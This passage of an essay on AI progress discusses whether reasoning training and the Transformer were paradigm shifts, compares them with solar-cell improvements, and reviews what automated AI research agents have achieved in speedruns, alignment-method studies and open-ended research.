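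Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate by Ho and a co-author that the shift to reasoning models is equivalent to a tenfold increase in the compute used for ordinary training. On a log scale, that is about two-fifths of the Transformer's gain at 2023 compute. The comparison is loose because reasoning models need much more compute for each answer.

OpenAI apparently achieved large gains from reasoning training without replacing the base model. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, an article in a trade newsletter, reports that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series were all built on GPT-4o. If so, reinforcement learning and other later training alone produced 18 months of improvement.

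Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, explains why this might have depended on the earlier training. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its successes, so it learns nothing from a problem it never solves. Suppose a model makes 64 attempts at each problem. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, the model will solve about 6% of the problems. If the chance is 10%, it will solve almost all of them. Ordinary training on text raised the success rate until reinforcement learning had enough successes to learn from, much as better front contacts made PERC worth adopting.

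The table applies the three signs of a paradigm switch to both changes.

| Sign | LSTM to Transformer | Reasoning training |
|---|---|---|
| New working principle? | Attention replaced the running summary. Both designs are neural networks trained by gradient descent. | Models learn from successful attempts as well as from text. The network is still a Transformer. |
| Did equipment and know-how lose their value? | LSTM designs and settings did. Graphics chips, text collections and most training methods remained useful. | Very little did. Developers reuse existing models and add sets of problems with checkable answers. |
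| Did the trend jump, or did engineers change what they measured? | Loss fell faster with added compute. Loss remained the main measure. | Capability scores have risen faster since 2024, though other causes may have contributed. Compute per answer became more important. |

If all silicon modules since the 1970s belong to one paradigm, then neither change was a switch to a new one. Developers still train neural networks by gradient descent, mostly on graphics chips, as they did with AlexNet in 2012. Reasoning training is especially similar to the change from Al-BSF to PERC cells, because it also added a stage to an existing process.

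A classification fine enough to count PERC and TOPCon as separate paradigms would also count the Transformer as one. But changes classified at the same level can differ greatly in importance. Switching from PERC to TOPCon cut cost per watt by about 8%, while switching from LSTMs to Transformers may have cut compute requirements several-hundredfold at 2023 scale.

### Whether progress needs another switch

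Millidge's account supports the view that deep learning has been one long paradigm. He says developers largely scaled up models and data from 2022 to 2024, though he sees signs that new algorithms have recently begun to contribute more. SemiAnalysis attributes the major recent gains to scaling up reinforcement learning. On this view, developers can make large gains by giving an existing method more compute, better text and more problems to train on.

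The most serious objection is that developers might run out of these inputs. Patel and Han point out that most of the collections they tested were selections from the same archive of web pages, and filtering can't improve a fixed archive indefinitely. Developers also use text written by AI models, but Patel and Han didn't test whether it can make up for a shortage of human writing. Reinforcement learning may ease the shortage in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check a model's attempts and turn the successful ones into training material. It is less clear how this would work in subjects where nobody can check answers quickly.

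Gundlach and colleagues, by contrast, describe long periods of refinement interrupted by rare changes of architecture, and suggest that future progress may depend on "discovering fundamentally new architectures".

Gundlach and colleagues' own results also suggest a reply. They estimate that the Transformer was about 77 times as efficient as an LSTM at 2017 compute levels, and several hundred times as efficient at 2023 levels. Developers got the additional benefit by scaling up, without changing architecture again. The study also includes only one change of architecture, too few to show how often progress needs one. But this reply depends on compute continuing to grow, and Gundlach and colleagues warn that energy or chip shortages could slow algorithmic progress too.

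In *The sample efficiency black hole*, Patel (2026) thinks AI may have made little progress on sample efficiency, which he defines as how much data a learner must see in a field before it can work there competently. Developers may instead have given their models a much broader range of examples. This is a reason to expect that deep learning will need a new principle to produce a system that learns a new job from as few examples as a person does.

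AI systems can become far more useful without learning from fewer examples, just as solar modules became more than two hundred times cheaper while their efficiency rose less than threefold. Whether another switch is needed depends on which measure has to improve, as it did with the S-curve. Greater sample efficiency may be unnecessary for cheap, reliable programming, where examples are plentiful, but essential for work that leaves few records.

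### What automated researchers have managed so far

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whom Patel and Han cite, says automated researchers could have found many past improvements in training data through simple testing. They could have filtered a dataset in different ways, trained a model on each version and kept the version that produced the best model.

AI systems have already made progress on tasks like this. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues asked AI agents to develop training methods that would reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and flattery, without much loss of general ability. The agents' best methods did better than those of 28 experienced human researchers and also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Starting the agents with human ideas didn't help. However, the human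 researchers had at most eight hours each and only one attempt. Existing benchmarks also measured all ten failures, so the agents had a clear target.

Agents have also helped set records in the speedrun. METR counted four records up to April 2026 that contestants credited partly to AI systems. All four were shallow or moderate improvements based on existing ideas. Many recent human records were too, and four cases are too few to show a difference between AI-assisted and human records. One system found that the training software had been ignoring a setting, a bug that human contestants had missed for months.

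In another version of the competition, contestants try to reduce the number of training steps, mainly by improving the method for updating the model's parameters. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes two coding agents that ran about 10,000 experiments over two weeks. Their best result was 2,930 steps, 2% below the human baseline of 2,990. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* reports a later experiment with 18 models, in which Claude Fable 5 reached 3,010 steps in its first day, still behind the earlier human baseline, and 2,726 after almost nine days.

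Agents have done less well at open-ended research. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, six days, and thousands of dollars of compute. The researchers who wrote those papers judged the results. The agents completed all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on either question. Two papers are a small sample, but the contrast with the benchmark results is what we would expect if agents are better at searching for improvements than at deciding what to look for.

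Access to compute may limit even a very good automated researcher. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme case in which better algorithms increase AI capabilities only if there is enough training compute to use them. A sudden improvement in algorithms would then have little effect until developers had built up enough compute. In Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, scale-dependence can be part of a plausible argument for or against rapid self-improvement, depending on other assumptions.

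Scale also affects which discoveries an automated researcher could make. If the curves fitted by Gundlach and colleagues are extended to smaller compute budgets, the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM disappears at around 10¹³ operations, though that is well below the range they used for the fit. They suggest that some algorithms could perform worse than existing ones in small experiments and better in large ones. Agents that run thousands of small experiments would probably discard such an algorithm.
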